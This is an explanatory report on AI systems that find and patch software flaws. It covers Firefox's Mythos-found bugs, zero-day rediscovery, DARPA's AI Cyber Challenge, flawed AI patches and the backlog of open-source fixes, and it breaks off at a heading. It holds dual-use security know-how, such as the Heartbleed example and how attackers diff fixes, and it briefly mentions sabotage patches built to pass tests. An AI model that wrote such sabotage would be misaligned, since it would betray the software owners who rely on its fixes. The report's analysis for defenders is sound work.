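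Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Some had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. An attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over a computer, because browsers run web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a successful attack can reach.

Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla also said that it had not seen a bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This is encouraging. Attackers have long had an advantage because a skilled person could spend months looking for one flaw, and no company could afford to search all its code that thoroughly. If AI makes such a search cheap, and attackers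 have nothing better than elite humans or similar AI, defenders can find what the attackers would have found.

Any one release of Firefox contains a finite number of flaws, but Mozilla keeps adding code, so it would have to "find them all" again for every release. The observation about elite researchers is based only on the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so it isn't evidence about those it missed.

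The number of flaws Mythos Preview finds in later releases would be a better test. If most of the flaws it can find have already been removed, later searches should find little besides flaws that programmers have added since, as in the later rows of the stock-and-flow table. If it keeps finding hundreds of old flaws each time, the 271 would look more like a sample from a large pool.

### When a stronger model arrives

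The jump from 22 flaws to 271 is also a reason to be wary of calling a program clean. Anyone who had judged Firefox by the Opus 4.6 results alone might have thought that few flaws remained. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody had shown that Opus 4.6 had found all the flaws it could, and the two searches may have differed in code coverage and computing time. Still, several of the roughly 50 partners in Anthropic's program reported a similar increase, saying that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

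The supply of flaws therefore depends on the skill of whoever is searching. A team can exhaust the flaws its current model can find, and a stronger model may then find more in the same code. Rescorla described the same thing with human searchers, mentioning flaws in OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, that the developers' own audits had missed.

A flaw does no harm as long as only defenders can find it. If defenders always get each stronger model first, and fix the flaws it finds before attackers have a comparable one, each new model creates a lot of work but few extra break-ins. If attackers get the model at the same time, they can search every program for flaws that defenders could not find before. Anthropic expected a lead of 6 to 12 months, which would be too short for a repair that takes two years.

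New models can't keep finding flaws forever in a program that never changes, since each has fewer left to find. But when one searcher finds nothing, there may still be flaws it missed. To show that a whole class of flaw is absent, developers need a different method, such as a mathematical proof.

### What rediscovery does to stocks of zero-days

Intelligence agencies, and companies that sell to them, keep stocks of zero-days to use later. In a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart found that the exploits in their data had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before they became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average closer to one year. The two figures may describe different kinds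 of exploits, because those that the RAND study's private group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

Those estimates date from 2017, and rediscovery now seems to be rising. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and says that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company gives no figure, but it is shortening its disclosure deadlines partly for this reason. In one small example, OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently picked out the faulty code behind four of six flaws that the maintainer of dnsmasq, a networking program, later fixed.

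Larger numbers come from Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models have found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September 8 and November 2, 2026, or 4.4% of the total of 37,966. VulnCheck attributes the rise to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else will find and fix the flaw first. The jump exaggerates the speed of the change, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches. The share is also no higher than the older estimates, though it is probably larger among findings that somebody has checked. The ledger supports the claim that AI searches now find some of the same flaws as other people, but it can't show how much the rate of duplication has risen.

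A private stock of flaws would shrink quickly if other people found the same flaws at a higher rate. If the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw stays at 5.7% a year, about 75% of the stock survives for five years. At 50% a year, only 3% survives. A defender's sweep can also remove many flaws at once. An agency that held ten Firefox zero-days in March 2026 may have lost several of them as users installed a single release in April.

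Agencies could respond by using their zero-days sooner, which might mean more attacks for a while. Ablon and Bogart already advised planners to rely on a particular zero-day mainly for short-term operations. Agencies could also replace the zero-days they lose. Even before AI could help, the median time to turn a flaw into a working exploit was 22 days, so the harder part would be finding new flaws. How hard that is depends on whether the supply really is shrinking.

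When different searchers find the same flaws more often, the reason may be that few flaws are left or that the searchers are using similar models. In the second case, a state with unusual methods, or a much stronger model of its own, could keep a stock of flaws that nobody else finds.

Either way, governments have a stronger case for reporting flaws instead of keeping them secret. A flaw that others are likely to find is less useful to an intelligence agency and more dangerous to the country's own citizens. Herr told CyberScoop in 2017 that a high rediscovery rate meant agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each decision more strictly. The first version of his study with Schneier and Morris suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws that the US government was keeping secret. The revised version dropped the thought experiment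 about intelligence agencies, so that figure deserves little weight. In one small check, the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools, only one of five serious flaws had already turned up in other people's attacks and been fixed.

Some zero-days will keep their value no matter how many people rediscover them, because they are in products whose makers no longer issue updates. Ablon and Bogart call these flaws "immortal".

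## How AI systems find and repair flaws

AI systems can now find and repair flaws without a person directing each step, but they became good at finding flaws before they became good at fixing them.

### From source code to tested patch

Most of these systems follow roughly the same steps. Heartbleed, a flaw in which OpenSSL trusted a length stated by the sender, is a convenient example, although it was found without AI.

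1. **Map the code.** The system builds the program and works out where data from outsiders enters. In OpenSSL, one such place is the code that answers heartbeat messages.
2. **Choose suspicious parts.** It cannot examine millions of lines equally closely, so it starts with risky operations, such as copying memory or opening an address that a user supplied.
3. **Form a hypothesis.** For example, if the stated length is larger than the real one, this line will copy memory from beyond the end of the message.
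4. **Confirm it.** The system writes an input that should trigger the fault and runs the program on it in a sandbox. If the fault occurs, the input is a proof of vulnerability.
5. **Write a patch.** It traces the fault to its cause and changes the code, in this case by comparing the two lengths.
6. **Test the patch.** It rebuilds the program, tries the triggering input again and runs the project's existing tests to see whether anything else broke. If a check fails, the system returns to step 5 with the error message.

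OpenSSF (2026), the Linux Foundation's security group, advises developers to use separate agents (AI models that use tools to carry out a task) to find flaws and to confirm them. An agent that does both often dismisses real flaws. OpenSSF also recommends repeating the search, because the same model may find a flaw on its third run that it missed on the first two.

### What language models add to older tools

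Programmers automated parts of this work long before language models existed. Static analysis searches code, without running it, for known patterns of mistakes, such as copying data without checking its length. It covers large programs quickly but raises many false alarms, often because the check that seems to be missing is elsewhere in the program.

Fuzzing looks for malformed inputs that crash a program. It needs a harness, a small piece of code that passes each input to the part under test. A modern fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and varies it further. Testers usually add a sanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. Without one, a fuzzer could trigger Heartbleed thousands of times and record nothing, because the server would send its reply and keep running.

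A crash is good evidence of a real fault, but a fuzzer finds crashes largely by chance, so it does badly when inputs must meet strict conditions. If a program begins by decompressing a file, almost any random change to the file makes that step fail before the fuzzer can reach the rest of the code. A language model can read the code, work out what format it expects and write a script that produces a suitable file. In a statement quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, Mozilla said that elite human researchers rely largely on reasoning through source code to find what fuzzers miss, and that computers had been unable to do this until a few months earlier.

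The methods also complement each other. If a model's input comes close to triggering a flaw but fails, a fuzzer may find one that works by varying it. The model can also use the fuzzer's records to identify parts of the program that no input has reached yet.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public competition for such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems had to work for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs written in C and Java. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by members of the winning team, reports that the organisers wrote most of them by hand so that the models could not have seen the answers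 in training. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two.

The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. The published percentages differ because the organisers revised the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. Carney, the program's manager, used the earlier total in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected figures.

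| | Share of 70 (Carney's slides) | Share of 63 (DARPA's corrected release) |
|---|---|---|
| Found: 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched: 43 | 61% | 68% |

According to the release, the 68% is a share of the vulnerabilities "identified", but 43 out of 54 is 80%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues, writing six months later, counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18 flaws DARPA counted during the same period.

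On average, teams submitted a patch within 45 minutes, compared with two hours in the semifinal. DARPA advertised a cost of about $152 per task. Carney defines this as the cost per success, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a correct grouping of these, so it is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that at least one team patched. Much of that money went on duplicate work, because seven teams were working on the same problems.

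To judge how much the language models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs usually need more structure. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. In 15 of those cases, the system was checking a recent change to the program, which narrowed the search. Both the fuzzer and the finalists' systems missed some flaws. Two of these, in the data-transfer program curl, required calculations such as encryption that the language models kept getting wrong.

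Reliability decided the ranking. Team Atlanta won with almost 80% more points than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, mainly because its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through. Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines of code, was large enough to use up a machine's disk or memory. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only standard techniques but ran reliably would have finished in the top three. The organisers supplied harnesses and build tools, which a system would often have to create for itself in an unfamiliar project.

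### Automated repair in late 2026

A year later, AI companies were running similar systems on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes one run on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The run confirmed 948 privilege-escalation flaws, which intruders with limited access to a system often need to gain more control. It also generated patches for them, at a total cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. "Scout" and "analyst" agents searched for flaws, and separate stages then validated each one, assessed whether an attacker could exploit it and wrote a patch. The kernel's maintainers must accept a patch before it becomes part of the kernel.

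OpenAI also works with outside researchers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the group Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The security company Wiz found the same flaw independently, and PHP's maintainers led the repair.

Google began offering its repair agent, CodeMender, as a managed service in July. The agent checks that each suspected flaw is real by building exploits and running them in a sandbox that the customer controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. In November, Google added controls on what such agents may do, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*.

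Google and OpenAI restrict their strongest tools because attackers could use them too. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that Google offered the model first to vetted defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that OpenAI published the code of its Codex Security command-line tool but kept the scanner behind an access check.

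Anthropic opened a free scanning service for open-source projects in October. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. The new service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Most of Anthropic's findings in other projects still await a fix.

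### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

Checking is harder for patches than for flaws. One triggering input is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but showing that the input no longer works doesn't prove that the flaw is gone. Suppose an AI system had to repair Heartbleed, and its triggering input stated a length of 60,000. It might write this:

```
if n > 1000: discard message
```

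The triggering input now fails and ordinary heartbeat messages, which are short, still get their replies, so the patch passes every test. But a sender who supplies 5 bytes and states a length of 1,000 still receives 995 bytes of the server's memory. Another patch might stop the leak by switching off heartbeats. It would pass the tests if none of them covered heartbeats, but any program that relied on the feature would stop working properly.

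AI systems have become much better at writing patches. An early Google system fixed 15% of the fuzzing crashes in its test set (Meta, 2025). Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with a model from early 2025 on the 63 flaws planted for DARPA's final. Given the inputs that triggered the flaws, it repaired 33 correctly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test with ten combinations of agent and newer model, each with three attempts per flaw. The best combination repaired about 45 flaws, or 71%, and the weakest about 36.

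In both studies, people also reviewed the patches by hand. Of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check in the earlier study, 20 were wrong. In Team Atlanta's study the share was between 20% and 40%, depending on the combination. Team Atlanta sorted its 145 wrong patches by cause, and some had more than one:

| What was wrong | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behavior changed | 55 | A correct check that also makes the program skip later steps |
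| Symptom treated, cause left | 38 | A larger buffer instead of a corrected length calculation |
| Check too weak | 28 | A size limit that still allows huge memory requests |
| Unsafe function or data type | 15 | Continued reliance on a length that the sender supplies |
| Wrong kind of defense | 15 | For a variant of the Log4j flaw, allowing some types of address instead of disabling the lookup |
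| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect repair |

In a case taken from Wireshark, many agents trying to repair a flaw similar to Heartbleed repeated the mistake behind it by trusting a length supplied by the sender.

Choosing among several patches helps. Team Atlanta gave another agent the candidate patches that had passed the tests and asked it to pick one, without telling it which were correct. The patches it chose did at least as well overall as those from the best single agent. Using more than three candidates didn't reliably improve the result.

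### The FLAWED study

Some of the worst results come from researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, who call bad AI patches FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"). They tested AI models on six serious flaws that each required changes in several files, functions or code paths to repair fully. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet, who helped write the study, said that all six flaws had been public for less than two months, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the real fixes.

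1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers used nine prompts and three software set-ups per flaw and ran each combination 20 times, producing 540 patches per model and flaw and 6,480 in all. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the repair, as a real bug report might. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix. They had expected more than 67% of the rest to be clean repairs. The results below combine 1Password's figures with the breakdown of failures in TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

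| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw removed, nothing else changed | 26.0% |
| Flaw removed, other behavior wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Flaw still open | 49.3% |
| Flaw removed, new flaw added | 2.3% |
| Flaw still open, new flaw added | 2.2% |

The "half" in the podcast's title refers to the last three rows, which total about 54%. The share of clean repairs rose only to 31% with correct guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile. The right repair for a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, was to replace an unsafe component, but both models often filtered out certain characters before they reached it instead. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* puts the share of robust repairs at 17%.

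These failure rates don't represent AI patches in general, because the researchers chose difficult flaws and results varied widely among the six. The flaws Team Atlanta worked on were generally easier, and its agents could try again after a failed test.

By the study's figures, installing 100 of these patches without review would remove about 48 flaws and add four or five. The researchers, quoted by TechRadar, still think that an unreviewed patch does more harm than good on average. They may be right, because the owner would believe that all 100 flaws were fixed, and about 20 of the patches would fix the flaw but break something else.

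The grading is open to criticism. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out that the two models under test also graded the patches. It says their grades agreed with the researchers' reviews only 65.9% of the time. For one Linux flaw, 248 patches reportedly repeated a mistake from the kernel maintainers' first fix, and the graders caught 24 of them. The post takes these facts from the researchers' paper, so its charge of disinformation is hard to sustain. However, the post's examples suggest that the true share of clean repairs is below 26%.

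Grading can also wrongly reject valid repairs. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (giovannigatti, 2026) evaluated five models on 20 real flaws and found that five of the security tests had done so. Correcting those tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points.

flyingpenguin's best objection is that 1Password did not measure how often human programmers get such repairs right. The kernel maintainers' faulty first fix suggests that the answer is well short of always.

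### Stronger checks and owners who repair their own code

When 1Password asked the AI companies for comment, Anthropic replied that models now generate patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended checking patches by running the code instead of just reading it, with human experts making the final decision. 1Password accepts that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. An attempt cost between $2 and $3, so at a success rate of 26%, a clean patch would take about four attempts and cost roughly $10. That figure excludes the larger expense of identifying which of the four patches is clean.

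Besides rerunning one input that triggered the flaw, a system can test the patch against every input known to trigger it, or fuzz the repaired program to look for a way around the fix. In DARPA's final, the team Shellphish fuzzed its patches for five minutes before submitting them, and all of those that Zhang and colleagues assessed were correct. Two teams that submitted patches in bursts had accuracy rates of 31.7% and 23.3%. Shellphish also filtered its patches strictly and repaired fewer flaws than the leaders, so fuzzing may not be the only reason for its accuracy. Where programmers have written an exact specification, a mathematical proof can rule out errors that no test triggered. Testing is also a weaker safeguard against deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur can design a patch to pass the tests.

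A program's own developers have an advantage over outsiders because they know what the code should do. They are the most likely to notice when a patch changes the program's behavior, which was the most common fault in Team Atlanta's wrong patches. They can also add a permanent test for each repaired flaw, as OpenSSF recommends, so that a later change doesn't bring the flaw back.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, including the 271 from the Mythos Preview evaluation. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though AI did not necessarily write the patches. Both companies can pay engineers to review patches to their own code. A volunteer who maintains a library alone may know the code just as well but has only evenings and weekends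 to review them.

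## Why most reported flaws stay unfixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. In June it added about 150 more, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic has also used its models to scan other people's open-source projects, and its running totals for that scan are the best public record of what happens to flaws after an AI system finds them. By November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and most of the models' findings had not reached a maintainer.

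### From candidate to fix

A candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model finds. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each candidate, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the program's maintainers. Anthropic sends unreviewed candidates directly to maintainers who ask for them. The maintainers then decide whether to fix the flaw.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
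|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May figures are from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, except the number of unreviewed reports, which is from Anthropic's update that month. The November figures are from Anthropic's dashboard for the scan (Anthropic, 2026).

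In May Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws, but rated only 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Most candidates are still waiting for review. Between May and November the models produced about 2,800 new ones a month, and the firms reviewed about 830. Many confirmed flaws are also waiting to be reported to maintainers. By November Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 findings but had sent maintainers only 1,862 reviewed reports. Some of the difference is repeats and bugs the maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says it also hasn't reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

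Of the flaws that did reach maintainers, 12% had a fix by November, up from 6% in May. Over those months maintainers released about 100 fixes a month, while the number of reported flaws grew by about 650 a month. At 100 fixes a month, they would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 still outstanding, even if no more arrived. Some will never get a fix, because the report is wrong or because the maintainers choose to leave a bug in code that an attacker could hardly reach.

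### Three counts that don't agree

Anthropic and VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, have published three figures that people use to judge how much the scan has achieved.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | Anthropic's public ledger | Entries marked "fixed" |
| 629 | Anthropic's dashboard | Reported flaws for which maintainers later released a fix |
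| 442 | VulnCheck | CVE numbers credited to Anthropic, whether or not a fix exists |

The ledger, which has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, had 7,349 entries in November. To avoid helping attackers, Anthropic at first publishes little more than a hash for each entry, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. It adds the status and severity ratings once it has reported the flaw, and the project and type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic doesn't define "fixed", but the label probably covers only fixes whose details are already public. There was a similar gap earlier in the year. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found 27 fixes in the ledger in June, although the dashboard had already shown 97 in May.

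The 629 includes fixes that Anthropic knows about but has not yet described in public. Both the 629 and the 217 date from November 2, though the 629 looked newer because EconoTimes repeated it on November 30. A fix counts as soon as the maintainers release it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, compiles the company's figure of 442 from CVE records, security advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger. The figure isn't a count of fixes, and maintainers can repair a flaw without requesting a CVE number. Some of the 442 may also be unrelated to Glasswing. When VulnCheck began counting in April, it found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, and only one explicitly mentioned Glasswing.

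The best available count of fixes is therefore 629. It is probably too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to search their code with Claude to find the change. The count also excludes any flaws that Glasswing's partners have fixed in their own software.

### Garrity's criticism and Anthropic's explanation

Garrity accepts that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities, but he thinks Glasswing's results fall far short of what Anthropic led people to expect. In VulnCheck's November analysis, he points out that the ledger gained 15 fixes in about two months while the models added nearly 12,000 findings. The 442 CVEs make up about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and he knows of only two that attackers have exploited. He also asks how Anthropic's true-positive rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while it marked so many findings as duplicates or withdrew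 them.

He is right that repairs are far behind discoveries, but comparing the 217 fixes with all candidates, of which they are 0.6%, exaggerates the gap, because most candidates have never reached anyone who could repair them. The dashboard shows far more fixes, though its figures for May and November can't show whether the pace has slowed since the summer.

The jump in duplicates from 2 to more than 1,600, which Garrity blamed on delay, is weak evidence of how often outsiders rediscover flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If others already knew about the bug, Anthropic marks the entry "withdrawn", a label that also covers retractions and corrected entries. There were 419 withdrawn entries. The earlier ledger also labelled its two entries "merged" rather than "duplicate",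 as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) notes.

By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that had asked for them in bulk. In November, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, it counted 3,225. The drop suggests that Anthropic wasted some maintainers' time, since some had probably received reports of the same bug more than once.

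Anthropic counts a reported bug as a true positive even if it is a duplicate or maintainers are unlikely to fix it. The true positive rate therefore shows how often the outside firms agree that a bug exists, but not how many of the bugs are new or worth fixing.

It is also hard to conclude much from the two exploited flaws. One, in the website-publishing program Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Two out of 442 is 0.45%, which isn't unusual, since attackers exploited fewer than 1% of all published flaws in 2025. The rate would also be low if defenders were repairing flaws before attackers found them, but it doesn't support the idea that Anthropic's findings are more dangerous than other people's.

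Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment when Poireault (2026) reported the criticism in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. But in May it had given three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some patches went unannounced, and open-source maintainers already had too much to do.

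The 90-day period explained many of the missing fixes in May, but it explains far fewer now, because it ended by August for all 1,596 flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in that group, about 60% of the group would still have no known fix. Some of the reports were surely false, since most had gone out without review, but at 90% accuracy false reports would account for only a small part of the shortfall. The remaining explanations are unannounced patches and overworked maintainers, and maintainers describe their overwork at length.

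### What a report costs a maintainer

A maintainer who receives a report has to reproduce the fault and decide whether it is a vulnerability. Work on a false report stops there, but if the vulnerability is real, somebody must also write and test a fix, work out which versions have the flaw and publish an advisory.

False reports used to be the main complaint. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless and written by AI, according to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Since the spring, nearly all the reports have described something real. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, considers accurate reports a much harder problem because his team can't in good conscience ignore them. He also complains that they often run to hundreds of lines for a simple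 bug.

OpenSSL's security team used to get about nine reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70, according to Poireault. Suppose a team can handle 20 a month. It can easily keep up with nine, but at 70 its backlog grows by 50 a month and reaches 300 after half a year. Better reports won't stop the backlog growing unless they let the team work more than three times as fast or somebody filters out most reports first. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Many of its reports were duplicates, because different researchers were searching with the same AI tools.

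curl's experience with Anthropic shows how the work adds up. On November 5 the project received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities in a single email, plus 23 ordinary bugs. The figure of 19 rejected out of 34 was an early count. In the final one the team had confirmed only five of the 45, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs at all. The last one had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

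Anthropic's rate of 94.2% and curl's of 11% are less contradictory than they seem, because 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real fault. Stenberg's team disagreed with Anthropic about how many of those faults were vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes the problems as more theoretical than those that users report, and sometimes unlikely to matter in practice. curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, and few other programs have had so many people looking for flaws in them. Mythos Preview found just one vulnerability when it searched curl earlier in the year, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*.

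But one serious report can justify reading many trivial ones, and maintainers who have given up reading AI reports would miss it. In September an Anthropic researcher reported a memory error in curl that might let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. An attack would be very difficult, but curl's maintainers rated the flaw "high", a level they had given to only two others since 2021. They confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

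Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July, which Stenberg calls possibly its best decision in a long while. His team went back to reviewing new features, several other projects also took a break, and none of curl's paying customers suffered. It is harder to know whether any attacker benefited. In late October, curl also began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that anyone could help. The team accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit those flaws before a release fixes them.

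### Companies that repair their own code

Companies have reported many more repairs. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's own code and suggests fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to help patch more than 2,100 flaws. The open-source scan had led to 97 patches by about the same time. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox and Anthropic's repairs to its own systems followed the same pattern.

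Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. A company can assign paid engineers to a flaw in its own software the day it finds out, and it doesn't have to contact a stranger, agree on a deadline or persuade anyone that the bug matters. It can also install the fix on its own servers immediately.

The comparison makes the companies look somewhat better than it should, because they choose what to scan and which results to announce. The 2,100 figure also doesn't show how many flaws the customers found or how serious they were. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, including 400 at the internet company Cloudflare, but Anthropic didn't say how many they had fixed in total. Even wealthy organisations can't always fix the flaws they find. Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used advanced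 AI models to find vulnerabilities "they are not equipped to fix".

### Attempts to relieve the maintainers

Anthropic pays outside firms to check findings before maintainers see them. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, more than three times as many as in May, and rejected 367 as false. This review spares maintainers some useless work, but it makes the firms a bottleneck and doesn't reduce the time needed to repair a flaw that passes.

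Sending a patch with the report is meant to reduce that time. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to include a candidate patch when its tools produce one, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. Trail of Bits, which works on OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, lists flaws with pull requests, proposed code changes that a maintainer can accept or reject. AI patches often fail review, so maintainers still have to check them. A few of the patches Anthropic sent curl were almost exactly right, but more often the team had to study the report and write the fix itself. Stenberg still asks people to send patches, because even an imperfect one helps explain the bug.

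Maintainers of important open-source projects can enroll in OSS Scanner, the free service that Anthropic opened in October, and receive the models' findings as soon as each scan ends, without the outside review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as being for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which rules out many of the projects that most need help. The scanner found curl's September flaw before the service's public launch, but the 45 reports curl received in November were so minor that Stenberg may reconsider taking part. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote about them.

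In May Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, to help maintainers sort and process bug reports. It later offered $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers secure their projects, after an earlier $4 million, according to SecurityWeek. The credits pay for using the model, which can write patches and sort reports, but not for the time volunteers spend reviewing the results.

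Between May and July, companies and foundations also announced at least five coalitions to speed up repairs. IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell, Chainguard started Athena, and Nvidia introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance. The Linux Foundation set up Akrites, and its forum for the financial industry set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance. Their priorities differ. Lightwell, for example, concentrates on the versions of open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers run, so other users will benefit only if its fixes also reach the original projects. All five are too new to have a record like Glasswing's.

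In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. If researchers sent their findings there first, it could merge the duplicate reports that Torvalds complained about before they reached a maintainer. It would not help much with a project like curl, where most of the November reports described separate, real bugs and someone who knew the code had to look at each one.

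## The time between a fix and its installation

Security engineers use the term "patch gap" for the delay between a fix's release and its installation on a given machine. It often has several stages. A programmer changes the main code, the project puts the change into a release, a company such as the maker of Ubuntu adapts it for its own package, and the server's owner installs the package and restarts the machine.

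Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. The fix for Heartbleed added a check on the stated length of a message, so anyone who read it could tell that earlier versions lacked that check. If the source code is secret, attackers can compare the compiled files instead, which is slower and takes more skill. AI speeds up both methods, because a model can read the changes, pick out the one that probably repaired a flaw, and try inputs on the old version until one exploits it.

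### The PHP emergency of October 2026

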